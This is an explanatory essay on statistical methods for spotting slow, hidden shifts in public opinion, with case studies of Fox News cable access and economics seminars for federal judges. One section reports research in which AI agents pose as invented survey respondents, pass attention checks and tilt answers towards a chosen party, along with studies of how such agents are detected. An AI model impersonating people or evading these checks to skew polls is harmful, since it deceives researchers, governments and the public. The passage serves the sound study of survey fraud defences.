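This example assumes that none of these problems exists, so sampling error is the only error. A pollster in Country B interviews 1,000 randomly chosen adults every month for 24 months. Support is near 50 per cent and would stay constant without the foreign ministry's campaign, which adds the same amount to support every month. The analyst fits a straight line to the polls and calls the slope real if chance alone would produce a slope at least that steep less than 5 per cent of the time. The smallest drift that this test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting (80 per cent power) can be calculated in four steps.

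1. The standard error of one poll, a measure of its typical sampling error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.0158, or 1.58 percentage points.
2. The months run from 1 to 24 with an average of 12.5. The squared distances from that average add up to 1,150. A longer series has a larger total, which makes the slope more precise.
3. The standard error of the slope is 1.58 / √1,150 = 0.047 points a month.
4. The 5 per cent test requires an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero, and 80 per cent power requires a further 0.84. Together that makes 2.8, and 2.8 × 0.047 = 0.13 points a month.

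Over the 23 months between the first and last polls, that drift adds up to 3 points. Country B's campaign moves opinion by 0.17 points a month, so two years of polls would probably reveal it. Interviewing 4,000 people instead of 1,000 halves the smallest detectable drift. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues' figures suggest that a poll's total error is twice its sampling error. If that were true of the monthly polls, and the errors varied independently from month to month, the smallest detectable drift would double to 0.26 points a month, or 6 points in two years.

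### When opinion wanders

That calculation unrealistically assumes a flat baseline. Food prices, scandals and films about farming would move support for the meat tax even without the campaign. A simple model of this is a random walk, in which natural events shift opinion each month by a random amount from where it ended the month before. Suppose these monthly steps are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

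Random steps partly cancel, so the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time. After T months it is 0.5 × √T points. A hidden drift of 0.1 points a month grows in proportion to time, so after T months it has added 0.1 × T. It stands out at the same strength as before when it is 2.8 times the typical wander:

0.1 × T = 2.8 × 0.5 × √T

√T = 14

T = 196 months

That is more than 16 years, by which time the campaign has moved opinion by almost 20 points. The calculation assumes that the analyst knows when the campaign might have begun and how much opinion naturally wanders, and that the pollster measures opinion perfectly by interviewing every adult every month. Monthly polls of 1,000 people would add only about five months to the wait. More interviews help so little because they don't reduce the uncertainty about what opinion would have done by itself.

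| Hidden drift, points a month | Monthly polls of 1,000 needed if opinion is otherwise flat | Months needed if opinion also wanders, interviewing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 | 22 |
| 0.17 (Country B) | 21 | 71 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 196 |
| 0.05 | 46 | 785 |

Halving the drift quadruples the wait in the last column. Country B's campaign lasts 60 months, so it would probably end before the evidence was strong enough for this test. Over two years, even a perfect measure of opinion could detect only drifts of about 0.29 points a month or more, nearly 7 points in total.

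The half-point wander is an assumption, but a plausible one. Over 16 years it would typically move opinion on an issue about 5.5 points from where it started, or 0.35 points a year, close to the average of 0.34 points a year across Rosenfeld's 483 American attitudes. The wait depends on the square of the wander, so if opinion wandered by only 0.25 points a month, the wait would fall from 196 months to 49. It would also be shorter if natural movements tended to fade instead of accumulating, as Kiley and Vaisey's findings on settled dispositions suggest they often do, and longer if those movements came in long runs, as they do when generational turnover pushes opinion the same way for decades. Analysts have to estimate the wander from past polls, and if an undetected campaign was already influencing those polls, they may mistake some of its effect for natural change.

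Ignoring the wander is worse than estimating it badly. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to 24 monthly polls of 1,000 people each and allows only for sampling error. If there is no campaign but opinion has the half-point wander, the slope will look statistically significant about 45 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent.

A comparison group addresses the problem directly, because the effects of events that move exposed and unexposed people alike cancel out when the analyst subtracts one group's change from the other's. Panel models of lasting change also help somewhat, by separating temporary answers from real conversions.

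### Raising the alarm month by month

The 196-month test gives one result, at the end of a fixed period. Someone watching for a campaign would prefer to check every month and stop when the evidence is strong enough. But repeating an ordinary 5 per cent test every month would raise the overall chance of a false alarm above 5 per cent. Sequential change detection, which statisticians developed largely for factories, controls how often false alarms occur. Its best-known method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

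CUSUM keeps a running score that rises when opinion rises faster than expected. To look for an upward drift of 0.1 points a month, the analyst subtracts half of that, 0.05, from each month's change in opinion:

new score = old score + this month's change − 0.05, or zero if the result is negative

If opinion changes by +0.4, −0.3 and +0.6 points in three successive months, the score goes to 0.35, then 0, then 0.55. Without a campaign, the monthly subtraction keeps pulling the score back towards zero. A campaign that adds 0.1 points a month more than offsets the subtraction, so the score tends to climb until it crosses the threshold that triggers the alarm.

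A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley's work on covert adversaries starts from the same trade-off. The table uses a standard approximation and the same assumptions as the last calculation, including a half-point wander and perfect measurement.

| Average time between false alarms on one issue | Threshold | Average wait before detecting a drift of 0.1 points a month | Movement the campaign has caused by then |
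|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 4.6 points | 60 months | 6 points |
| 200 years | 9.3 points | 149 months | 15 points |

At the lower threshold, CUSUM takes 60 months rather than the fixed test's 196, mainly because it allows a higher risk of false alarms. Over 196 months without a campaign, it would have a roughly even chance of raising one. That trade-off would be worthwhile for some purposes. With the same settings, CUSUM would detect Country B's faster campaign after about 35 months on average, when the ministry still had two years of the campaign left.

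The method would raise the same alarm, after the same average wait, in Country A, where support rises just as fast because of turnover, a drought and a food scare. Subtracting the expected effect of turnover would help, but nobody can predict when a drought will happen. Investigators can use the alarm only to decide when to start looking for a cause.

### Two hundred issues at once

A monitoring office cannot know in advance which issue a slow campaign will target, so it would have to track many. Suppose it tracks 200 issues, none of them targeted, and applies a correctly calibrated 5 per cent test to each. It should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms. If it ignored natural changes in opinion and judged two-year trends by sampling error alone, the 45 per cent false alarm rate would produce about 90.

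Suppose one of the 200 issues does have a campaign behind it, and the test has an 80 per cent chance of catching it. The office will still flag about ten issues that have no campaign, so each flagged issue has only about a 7 per cent chance of being the one that does. Related opinions also tend to move together. A recession might cause the test to flag welfare, taxes and immigration in the same quarter, which could easily look like coordination.

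The office could demand stronger evidence by dividing the 5 per cent among the 200 issues. Each issue would then have a false-alarm rate of 0.025 per cent, and the chance of any false alarm would stay below 5 per cent. But the multiplier would rise from 2.8 to 4.5, and the wait to detect a drift of 0.1 points a month would grow from 196 months to 507, or 42 years. CUSUM has the same problem. With one false alarm every 20 years on each issue, the office would receive ten a year. Cutting that to one a year would require the higher threshold, which would raise the average wait to more than 12 years. Investigators could reduce the problem by choosing a short list of issues in advance, based on what likely operators want, but they might leave out the targeted issue.

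### Answers that no member of the public gave

These calculations hold only if the respondents are real people answering for themselves. In 2024 the British polling company YouGov ran a survey for the Bible Society, a Christian charity, and found that 12 per cent of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly, up from 8 per cent in 2018. A patient campaign might produce a slow drift like this, about 0.06 percentage points a month. The Society published the result in April 2025 as *The Quiet Revival*, and newspapers reported a return to faith among the young.

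Surveys that chose their respondents at random had found no revival. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* (2026) compared the claim with the British Social Attitudes survey, in which churchgoing Christians fell from 12 per cent of adults in 2018 to 9 per cent in 2024. YouGov later re-examined its data and found that it had not properly applied some of its own checks, and that there were enough fraudulent respondents to move the main result by a few points. Because religious practice varies with ethnicity, YouGov's survey had set quotas for young people by ethnic group. The quotas made it vulnerable to fraud, since genuine respondents are scarce in hard-to-reach groups and fraudsters target those groups in the hope of more paid surveys. The Society withdrew the study in March 2026, almost a year after publishing it.

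YouGov did not say that AI had written the false answers, and people have cheated on paid surveys for years. AI could make the cheating cheaper and help people use it to push poll results in a political direction. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes online surveys as an invented person, keeping its answers consistent with that person's age, income and education. Researchers use attention checks, questions with an obvious right answer, to catch careless people and simple bots. The agent made ten errors in 6,000 trials of these checks, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent.

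Westwood then told the agent to favour one party. It kept stating its invented character's party affiliation, but its answers about candidates and the president shifted almost completely to the chosen side. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents, adding between 10 and 52 such answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. Adding between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. These figures are calculations about close races, and Westwood did not insert any answers into a real poll.

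Creating a slow trend would take a similar number. If support for the meat tax is really 50 per cent and 60 of a poll's 1,000 respondents are agents that always say yes, the poll will show 53 per cent. If the agents' share grew to that level over two years, the polls would show a false rise the size of the smallest drift in the first calculation. Agents that always said no could help a hidden campaign more, by cancelling a real rise of three points so that the published trend stayed flat.

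Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account in a managed panel. Panel companies track each member's account, device and answers across many surveys, and look for accounts that behave alike. An operator would have to build believable histories for dozens of fake members and get them selected for the right poll. One author works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. The distinction is still fair, because Westwood tested the agent's answers and not its ability to keep an account.

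### How much contamination there is

The problem seems to vary widely between suppliers. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 per cent at Prolific, statistically indistinguishable from the in-person group, to 41 per cent at MTurk, a long-established marketplace for small online tasks. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text, so the rates are not a count of AI agents.

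Contamination also changed the results. MTurk respondents rated the ethics of using AI to complete surveys at 2.33 on average, compared with 0.86 among people interviewed in person. After the researchers removed the suspect answers, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. An analyst studying public attitudes to AI could have mistaken the agents' answers for public tolerance.

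Real survey respondents can also ask a chatbot for help. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their 712,930 survey submissions. The chatbot had helped with 1 per cent of the submissions, and the rate did not rise detectably in more than three years. Just 5 per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. About half of the assisted submissions involved attitudes, preferences or other personal matters. Even if the chatbot had pushed all of those answers in the same direction, an evenly divided poll would have moved by only about 0.3 points. The study did not cover other chatbots, which most of these workers also used.

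Today's low rates may not last. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI agents in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*. Three ran freely available models on the researchers' own computer, so they cost only electricity, and they performed about as well as the commercial agents. No single check reliably caught all nine, although written answers separated them from people better than timing or ratings did.

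Cost offers less protection against a political operator than against a fraudster. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one specialist who knew the detection tests in advance built an agent that the tests never caught. The agent cost $6.23 per survey and earned $1, so Zhang and colleagues doubted that anyone would use such an agent for profit. A government trying to distort a poll does not need to make a profit. Agents can also do damage without a political motive. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on that study, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out that an agent can answer fluently about a shampoo it has never used, and that governments rely on surveys to notice when social conditions change.

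### Keeping the respondents real

The strongest practical defence is to choose the respondents instead of letting them volunteer. In address-based recruitment, researchers draw home addresses at random and invite people by post. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on bogus respondents (2026) explains why this defeats mass fraud. In surveys that anyone may join, someone with five accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could in theory earn $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's panel have one account each, take fewer than two surveys a month and receive about $11 for each, so a cheat could earn only about $22 a month. The bar on volunteering matters more to a political operator. To place 60 agents in a sample of 1,000, the operator would have to control the answers of 60 households that the researchers had picked at random.

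Random selection is expensive mostly because it takes labour and time. Pew has to post letters, follow up with people who do not reply and offer telephone interviews to those unwilling to answer online. Random selection also does not solve the problem of 2012, because people who accept an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. RAND reduced that problem by persuading about 80 per cent of its panel to answer each time. It paid only two dollars per interview, but building and maintaining such a panel costs far more than those payments.

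In-person interviews make it hardest for an AI agent to take part, because an interviewer sees who is answering. They are also slow and need trained staff in every region. The British Social Attitudes survey moved away from them, at least briefly, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Such a move can distort the measured trend, because people may answer a sensitive question differently on a screen than to an interviewer in person.

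Verified panels cost less. The company running one lets people volunteer but checks their identity and follows their behaviour over time. YouGov says that under 1 per cent of its British panel members now fail its tests, but this is the company's own figure and excludes any fraud the tests miss. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) promotes a verified panel as an answer to Westwood, but in Zhang and colleagues' study 8.6 per cent of Verasight's 105 respondents failed at least one of the five tests. *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), from the research organisation NORC, warns that overly strict exclusion can distort findings because it removes some real people who are unusual. A pollster who tightens the checks halfway through a series may also create a sudden change in the trend. YouGov could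 not apply all its newer checks to its 2024 data, which makes old and new results harder to compare.

A few good surveys can replace many cheap ones for detecting slow trends. Three yearly surveys of 3,000 randomly selected people each, spanning two years, could detect a drift of 0.15 points a month with 80 per cent power if sampling error were the only problem. The 24 monthly polls of 1,000 people could detect a drift of 0.13 points a month, but needed 24,000 interviews instead of 9,000. Neither design would shorten the 196-month wait, which is due to natural changes in opinion.

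## Fox News: influence found through uneven access

A suspected source's effect is easier to separate from natural changes in opinion when the source reached only some of the people who lived through those changes. In the late 1990s, some American towns had Fox News on cable and neighbouring towns did not, and two economists used the difference to measure an effect far too small for national polls to isolate. Fox News, a conservative channel that Rupert Murdoch launched in October 1996, broadcast openly, so its influence counts as natural change under the definition used here. The same method would work on a channel with a hidden purpose, because it measures a source's effect regardless of the source's motives.

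*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) matched cable listings with election results in 9,256 towns across 28 states. By November 2000, cable companies carried Fox News in 20 per cent of those towns. Which towns got it depended partly on business accidents. Most had a single cable company with limited channel space, and each company made its own deal with Fox. AT&T Broadband, which had bought one of the first companies to sign, offered the channel in about a third of its towns, compared with 7.5 per cent for Adelphia, which signed late.

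### Subtracting one change from another

DellaVigna and Kaplan used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among the exposed) − (change among the unexposed)

Here it is applied to the average Republican share of the two-party presidential vote.

| | 1996 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with Fox News by 2000 | 47.9% | 53.8% | +5.9 points |
| Towns without it | 46.7% | 53.8% | +7.1 points |
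| Difference between the changes | | | −1.2 points |

Anything that moved the whole country towards the Republicans contributed to both the 5.9 and the 7.1 points, so the subtraction removes it. The method also removes any permanent gap between the groups, because it compares each group with its own past. The remaining difference is the estimated effect of the channel. Taken at face value, these figures imply that Fox News reduced the Republican vote.

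Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups of towns would have changed equally without Fox News, an assumption economists call parallel trends. But the towns with the channel were larger and more urban, and their cable systems averaged 44.5 channels compared with 24.7 elsewhere, so their votes may have changed differently anyway. The averages also give a village the same weight as a city. When DellaVigna and Kaplan weighted the towns by votes cast, the difference shrank to −0.25 points, which could be due to chance. When they adjusted for population and cable system, it turned positive. Their two preferred estimates also compare each town with others in the same congressional district or the same county, and put the channel's effect at 0.4 and 0.7 points in the Republicans' favour.

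Fox News was available to about a third of the population, so DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated a national effect of 0.19 points, or about 200,000 votes. Over four years, that averages 0.004 points a month. At best, two years of monthly polls could detect a drift of 0.13 points a month, about 30 times as large. In Florida, which decided the 2000 election, the same rough calculation gives an effect of 10,757 votes, and George W. Bush won the state by 537.

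### Were the towns alike beforehand?

An estimate that changes sign as analysts add adjustments is suspect, and DellaVigna and Kaplan ran several checks. Among towns in the same district with similar cable systems, the Republican vote in 1996 did not predict which towns carried Fox News. Taken together, 24 measures of the towns' populations did not predict this either.

They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist. Voting in towns that had Fox News by 2000 had not shifted differently from voting in other towns between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996. Voting in towns that had the channel in 2003 but not in 2000 did not shift differently between 1996 and 2000. If Fox had picked towns that were already turning Republican, at least one of these tests should have shown it.

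To estimate how many viewers the channel persuaded, DellaVigna and Kaplan divided its effect on votes by its effect on viewing. In the comparison within districts, having Fox News on cable raised the share of residents who had watched it in the past week by about 12.7 percentage points. Dividing the effect on votes, 0.42 points, by 12.7, with a small correction for turnout, gives 3.4 per cent. The comparison within counties gives 8.3 per cent. So Fox News persuaded between 3 and 8 per cent of the viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican. The range rises to 11 to 28 per cent if viewers are limited to people who watched for at least half an hour at a stretch, because the same effect on votes is divided among fewer people.

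The result also depended on other choices. An earlier draft found no effect. It covered 24 states, weighted every town equally and included several hundred towns with doubtful data. DellaVigna and Kaplan give good reasons for preferring the later version, but a sceptic could reply that an effect of half a point should not depend on these choices.

Ten years later, Martin and Yurukoglu found a more damaging problem. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), they checked the listings against better data from the ratings company Nielsen and found that nearly 40 per cent of the supposedly unexposed towns did have Fox News on cable. With corrected data, the estimated effect fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

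### Channel numbers

By 2002 the great majority of cable subscribers could watch Fox News, so comparing towns with and without it no longer worked. Martin and Yurukoglu instead compared the channel's position in each town's line-up. People changing channels tend to start from the popular low numbers and stop at something nearby, so they watch a channel more at position 25 than at position 65. Cable companies had often given new channels the next free number and rarely moved them afterwards.

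A channel's position can therefore serve as what economists call an instrument, something that changes how much people watch but has no other connection with how they vote. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how viewing varies with position. Moving Fox News down the dial by one standard deviation added about 2.5 minutes of viewing a week.
2. Estimate how votes vary with position. In the 2008 presidential election, the same move went with a Republican share about 0.3 points higher.
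3. Divide the second figure by the first, which gives 0.12 points for each extra minute a week.

Martin and Yurukoglu found evidence against the objection that cable companies put Fox News on low channel numbers where conservatives lived. Its position did not predict Republican votes or donations in 1996, before the channel could have affected either. Satellite subscribers were also an unusually good comparison group, because they lived in the same postal areas but saw a single national line-up. If Fox News had low channel numbers on cable wherever people already liked it, satellite subscribers in those areas should have watched it more too, but they did not.

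The range of plausible effects also included zero when the comparison was restricted to places within the same county. And 2.5 minutes of viewing a week is a narrow basis for judging a whole channel. To estimate the channel's full effect, Martin and Yurukoglu built a model in which viewers prefer channels close to their own views and gradually move towards the views of the channels they watch. The model implies that without Fox News on cable, the Republican share would have been lower by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008, as the channel's audience grew and its coverage moved right. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that these effects were larger than expected. They depend much more on the model's assumptions than the 0.3-point estimate does.

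Researchers still use channel position. The blog post *The impact of Fox News on American democracy* (2025) describes a study by Elliott Ash and colleagues of about 661,000 Americans surveyed between 2000 and 2020. In recent years, the share of people calling themselves Republicans was about one point higher where Fox News's channel position was one standard deviation lower. Depending on the measure, the effects became statistically significant only in 2009–2012 or later, more than a decade after the channel's launch. A weakness, according to the post, is that Ash and colleagues had both viewing figures and channel positions for only four of the years, so they mostly linked position directly to opinion without showing that viewing connected the two. Li and Martin (2025), in *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements*, found that exposure to Fox News also helped candidates of the Tea Party,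 a conservative movement within the Republican Party, raise money and win primary votes in the 2010 elections.

All these answers came late. The first study appeared seven years after the election it explained, and the second nine years after.

### What a comparison group does for the polls

Suppose the pollster in the earlier example interviews 1,000 people a month who are exposed to a suspected source and 1,000 who are not, and tracks the gap between the two groups' opinions. Natural changes that affect both groups equally don't alter this gap, which removes the cause of the 196-month wait.

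The gap between the two groups has more sampling error than either poll alone, because it combines the errors of both. The standard error of the monthly gap is 1.58 × √2 = 2.24 points. Following the earlier steps, the smallest detectable growth in the gap is 2.8 × 2.24 / √1,150 = 0.185 points a month, or about 4.4 points over 24 months. With 10,000 people in each group, the error shrinks by a factor of √10, and the smallest detectable growth over 24 months falls to about 1.4 points.

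Larger samples therefore help again. With 10,000 in each group, a gap growing by 0.1 points a month would take 17 months to detect.

That figure holds only if both groups undergo the same natural changes. If they share most of those changes but the gap between them still moves randomly by 0.25 points a month, half as much as national opinion does, detecting the same growth would take 49 months. Interviewing more people would not shorten that time, so finding two well-matched groups matters more than having a very large sample of either.

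### Uneven access to AI

Access to AI systems has been uneven too, though usually for short periods. On 31 March 2023 the Italian government banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy until the government lifted the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares the work of software developers in Italy with that of developers in France or Portugal before, during and after the ban, but it doesn't measure their opinions.

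A study of a ban on news outlets comes closer to measuring opinion. In *Censorship in Democracy*, Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2025) studied the European Union's 2022 ban on Russian state-backed outlets, applying difference-in-differences to 677,780 tweets from 146,633 users. They found that the ban reduced pro-Russian content. But people who lose a source of links may post less without changing their minds.

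Outages are far more common than bans. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) catalogued 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, about a third fewer accounts than usual released new automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain, while programs already running kept trading. An outage this short can reveal the effect of losing an AI assistant because programmers feel the loss the same day. But a campaign moving opinion at Country B's speed would gain only about 0.002 points in eight hours.

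Companies also release products in some countries before others. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that petitions in Australia and the other countries had been following parallel trends. They found that access to the tool lengthened the median petition by 54 words, or 49 per cent, and made petitions more alike, but did not help them attract signatures or comments.

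Eleven weeks was long enough to measure text, but at Country B's pace, opinion would move by only 0.42 points in that time. Detecting that change with separate samples before and after would take more than 400,000 people in each group each time.

When a product is released worldwide on a single day, researchers can compare behaviour before and after the release, but they have no unexposed country to use as a control. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that posts on one platform became more polarised after ChatGPT's launch in late November 2022. American midterm elections had taken place three weeks earlier, so the researchers repeated the analysis with false launch dates to check that other events were not responsible. They present the result as a change in what people posted, not in what people believed.

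The closest equivalent of a channel number may be the assistant that comes preinstalled on a phone or in a browser, since many people never change it. But people choose their phones, and buyers of different brands may also differ in politics. A forced switch would be more useful. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) revisits a case from Piedmont, Italy, where western towns had to move to digital television before the 2010 regional elections and eastern towns moved later. The switch ended western viewers' reliance on analogue channels that were mostly under Silvio Berlusconi's influence, and researchers could compare towns on either side of the boundary. Researchers could make a similar comparison if a school system or large employer replaced one assistant with another on a fixed date.

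No known study has used any of these kinds of uneven access to AI to measure public opinion. Companies could create better comparisons by withholding a change from randomly chosen users, but outside researchers mostly have to wait for uneven access to arise by accident.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Chatbot users may react differently to the news from non-users. Suppose chatbot users live mostly in cities, and a food scare raises support for the meat tax by four points among them but by two among everyone else. Subtracting the second change from the first would wrongly attribute two points to the chatbot. Comparing countries carries the same risk. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the result of the 2024 American presidential election brought more politics into chatbot conversations inside and outside the United States, but changed the stances and emotional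 tone of political conversations mainly among Americans.

Grouping people by access instead of use removes part of the self-selection problem, because individuals decide whether to use a tool but usually not when it reaches their country. Corpus and colleagues did this, as DellaVigna and Kaplan had done with cable. Grouping by access also dilutes the measured effect, since some people with access never use the tool.

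Influence also reaches the comparison group. In the towns without Fox News on cable, 2.6 per cent of residents still watched at least half an hour of it a week, possibly by satellite. *Media Slant* found that where Fox News had a lower channel number, local newspapers carried more text resembling its broadcasts, so even people who never watched it could have absorbed some of its language. Chatbot users likewise tell friends and colleagues what they have read. If a campaign moves users by three points and the people around them by 1.2, the measured gap is 1.8 points, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many interviews as detecting a three-point gap. If the influence spreads equally to everyone, the whole country moves but the gap is zero, so the lack of a gap does not rule out influence from a suspected source.

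When nearly everyone uses the same few assistants, researchers lose their unexposed comparison group. People who don't use them are likely to be unusual, and they may still read AI summaries in search results. Researchers can instead compare heavy users with light ones, as Martin and Yurukoglu did with minutes of viewing. But heavy users differ from light users in many other ways, so researchers need a factor that affects how much people use an assistant but doesn't depend on their opinions, as channel number did for viewing.

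When a campaign is hidden, it is also hard to find out who was exposed. DellaVigna and Kaplan could look up each town in a printed cable directory, though the directory was often wrong. No directory lists the readers of Country B's planted accounts, and the ministry could spread its posts evenly across the country so that no region could serve as a comparison. The method is therefore better suited to testing a known chatbot than to finding unknown accounts.

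### Recruiting the groups early

Researchers could study Fox News's influence years after the channel launched because officials had kept election results from before it existed. Town-level voting figures for 1992 were still so hard to find that some checks covered fewer than half the towns. Nobody keeps a town-by-town archive of opinion on a meat tax or on regulating AI, so researchers who wait until they suspect a chatbot of shifting opinion will have no earlier answers to compare with later ones.

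They would need to recruit both groups while many people still do not use the assistant, and record which assistants people use, how often and since when. Questioning the same people each time takes far fewer interviews. If people's answers two years apart correlate at 0.7, interviewing 10,000 people in each group at the start and again at the end, 40,000 interviews in all, can detect a gap of about 1.5 points. Monthly samples of new people need 480,000 interviews to detect a gap of 1.4 points.

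The unexposed group must also start large enough to allow for members leaving it as the technology spreads. If 3 per cent of those remaining start using the assistant each month, fewer than half of the original group will still be unexposed after two years, so a study that needs 10,000 unexposed people at the end has to begin with about 21,000.

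## Economics seminars for federal judges: a shift among elites

Polling does not work well on judges, legislators and senior officials. The United States has about 180 circuit judges, who hear appeals, and about 680 district judges, who run trials, too few for a monthly poll of 1,000. Yet one judge's change of mind can matter more than thousands of voters' because circuit rulings bind later cases. Unlike voters, judges leave decades of signed and dated decisions, many with written reasons. Researchers can study these long afterwards, provided they can find out who tried to influence the judges and when.

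In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) measured the effects of the Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a residential course that about 40 per cent of sitting federal judges had taken by 1990. The course was lawful and its organisers ran it openly, so any change it caused counts as natural. But it pushed a small, powerful group in one broad direction for two decades, and nobody knew how far it had moved them until long afterwards. The first class met in 1976, the researchers wrote their first draft in 2016, and *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version in February 2026.

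### Two weeks in Florida

Henry Manne, a law professor, ran the course from the Law and Economics Center, which began at the University of Miami and ended up at George Mason University in Virginia. "Law and economics" is a school of legal thought that assesses legal rules by their costs and benefits. *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* (Butler, 1999) is an account of the course by a former director of the centre. Manne invited all federal judges, paid their expenses and admitted them in the order they applied. Nineteen came to the first session, in Key Largo. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, with about 25 judges in a class.

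Corporations and conservative foundations paid for much of the program. Manne recalled writing to eleven major companies, with an emphasis on antitrust law, and receiving $10,000 from each. *The Wall Street Journal* described the first class within weeks, and in January 1980 *The Washington Post* reported the corporate funding on its front page. That August, the judiciary's ethics committee advised that judges could accept the trip as a gift if they reported it, unless a sponsor was involved, or likely to be involved, in related litigation.

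The list of lecturers made the course look more balanced than it was. It included Milton Friedman, the best-known advocate of free markets, and Paul Samuelson, who told the judges he was there to provide "ideological balance" but then talked mostly about finance and personal investments. George Priest, another regular instructor, observed that Manne kept the liberal economists to topics far from their own fields.

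### Comparing attenders with attenders

Ash and colleagues applied difference-in-differences only to judges who attended, comparing, for example, one who went in 1978 with one who went in 1984. They excluded judges who never attended because future attenders already used more economic language than colleagues on the same court, and the two groups' decisions were following different trends. Their design assumes only that, without the seminar, judges who attended in different years would have followed parallel trends. Timing was partly a matter of chance, since late applicants to a full class were moved to the next session. The party of the president who appointed a judge did not predict the year of attendance, although older judges tended to go earlier.

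Judges' decisions could also change because their cases changed. Circuit courts assign nearly all cases at random to panels of three, so judges on the same court in the same year face a similar mix. Ash and colleagues therefore compared judges within each court and year. They also checked that judges did not sit on more economics cases after the course. Earlier research had questioned whether four of the courts assigned cases at random, but the main results held when they were excluded.

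To measure language, the researchers started with a list of terms typical of law and economics, such as "externality" and "transaction costs". These terms are so rare in judicial opinions that most counts are zero, so the researchers used word embeddings, which represent words as points in space, with words used in similar contexts close together. An opinion scores highly if its vocabulary lies near the terms on the list, even if it contains none of them.

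To study judges' decisions, the researchers looked at circuit judges' votes against federal labour agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency, and at a separate database in which people had coded 5 per cent of cases as liberal or conservative. In the district courts, they looked at whether convicted defendants went to prison. An estimate at least twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

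| Outcome | Years covered | Change after attending | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic language in opinions | Within six years of the course | +0.36 SD | 0.13 |
| | All years | +0.03 SD | 0.10 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Within six years | +16 points | 7 |
| | All years | +17 points | 5 |
| Conservative votes in economics cases | Within six years | +30 points | 13 |
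| | All years | +5 points | 7 |
| Conservative votes in other cases | Within six years | +6 points | 7 |
| Prison sentences | Within five years | +6 points | 3 |

The changes were clearest on the subjects that law and economics covered most. Judges did not start writing more like law professors in general, as they might have after any academic course. Prison sentences rose by 8 points for non-drug crimes and 5 for drug crimes. Ash and colleagues connect the difference to instructors such as Friedman, who wanted drugs legalised, but it is small relative to its margin of error and could easily be due to chance.

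The 16-point figure also warrants some caution. According to the study's appendix, judges voted against these agencies 87 per cent of the time on average, so the average judge's rate could rise by only 13 points.

### A tenth of the national shift, perhaps

Between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, circuit judges became about 20 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively. Ash and colleagues took their smallest estimate of the effect of attending a seminar on votes in economics cases, 5 points, and multiplied it by the 40 per cent of circuit judges who had attended. The result is 2 points, which is a tenth of the shift and averages less than 0.01 points a month.

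The 5-point estimate has a standard error of 7, so the same arithmetic gives a range from below zero to nearly two fifths of the shift. Earlier versions of the study estimated a larger share. The Why Axis' *How an ideological boot camp turned the federal judiciary conservative* reports a draft estimate of a third or more.

By 2005, circuit judges who had attended the course had written the lead opinion in 28,720 cases, and later circuit cases had cited those opinions more than 300,000 times. Most of those cases would probably have come out the same way without the course. But where the course did change a ruling, that ruling remained a precedent after the course ended, which is a kind of lock-in.

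### Judges chose to go

The most serious objection is that judges may have signed up because they were already changing their minds. Their use of economic language counts against this, since it showed no trend before they attended and then jumped. But in most versions of the analysis, their votes against the agencies were already rising in the three years before the course. When Ash and colleagues allowed each judge a separate trend, the earlier rise disappeared and the jump remained. They still concede that some judges may have been becoming more conservative and that this could have influenced when they attended.

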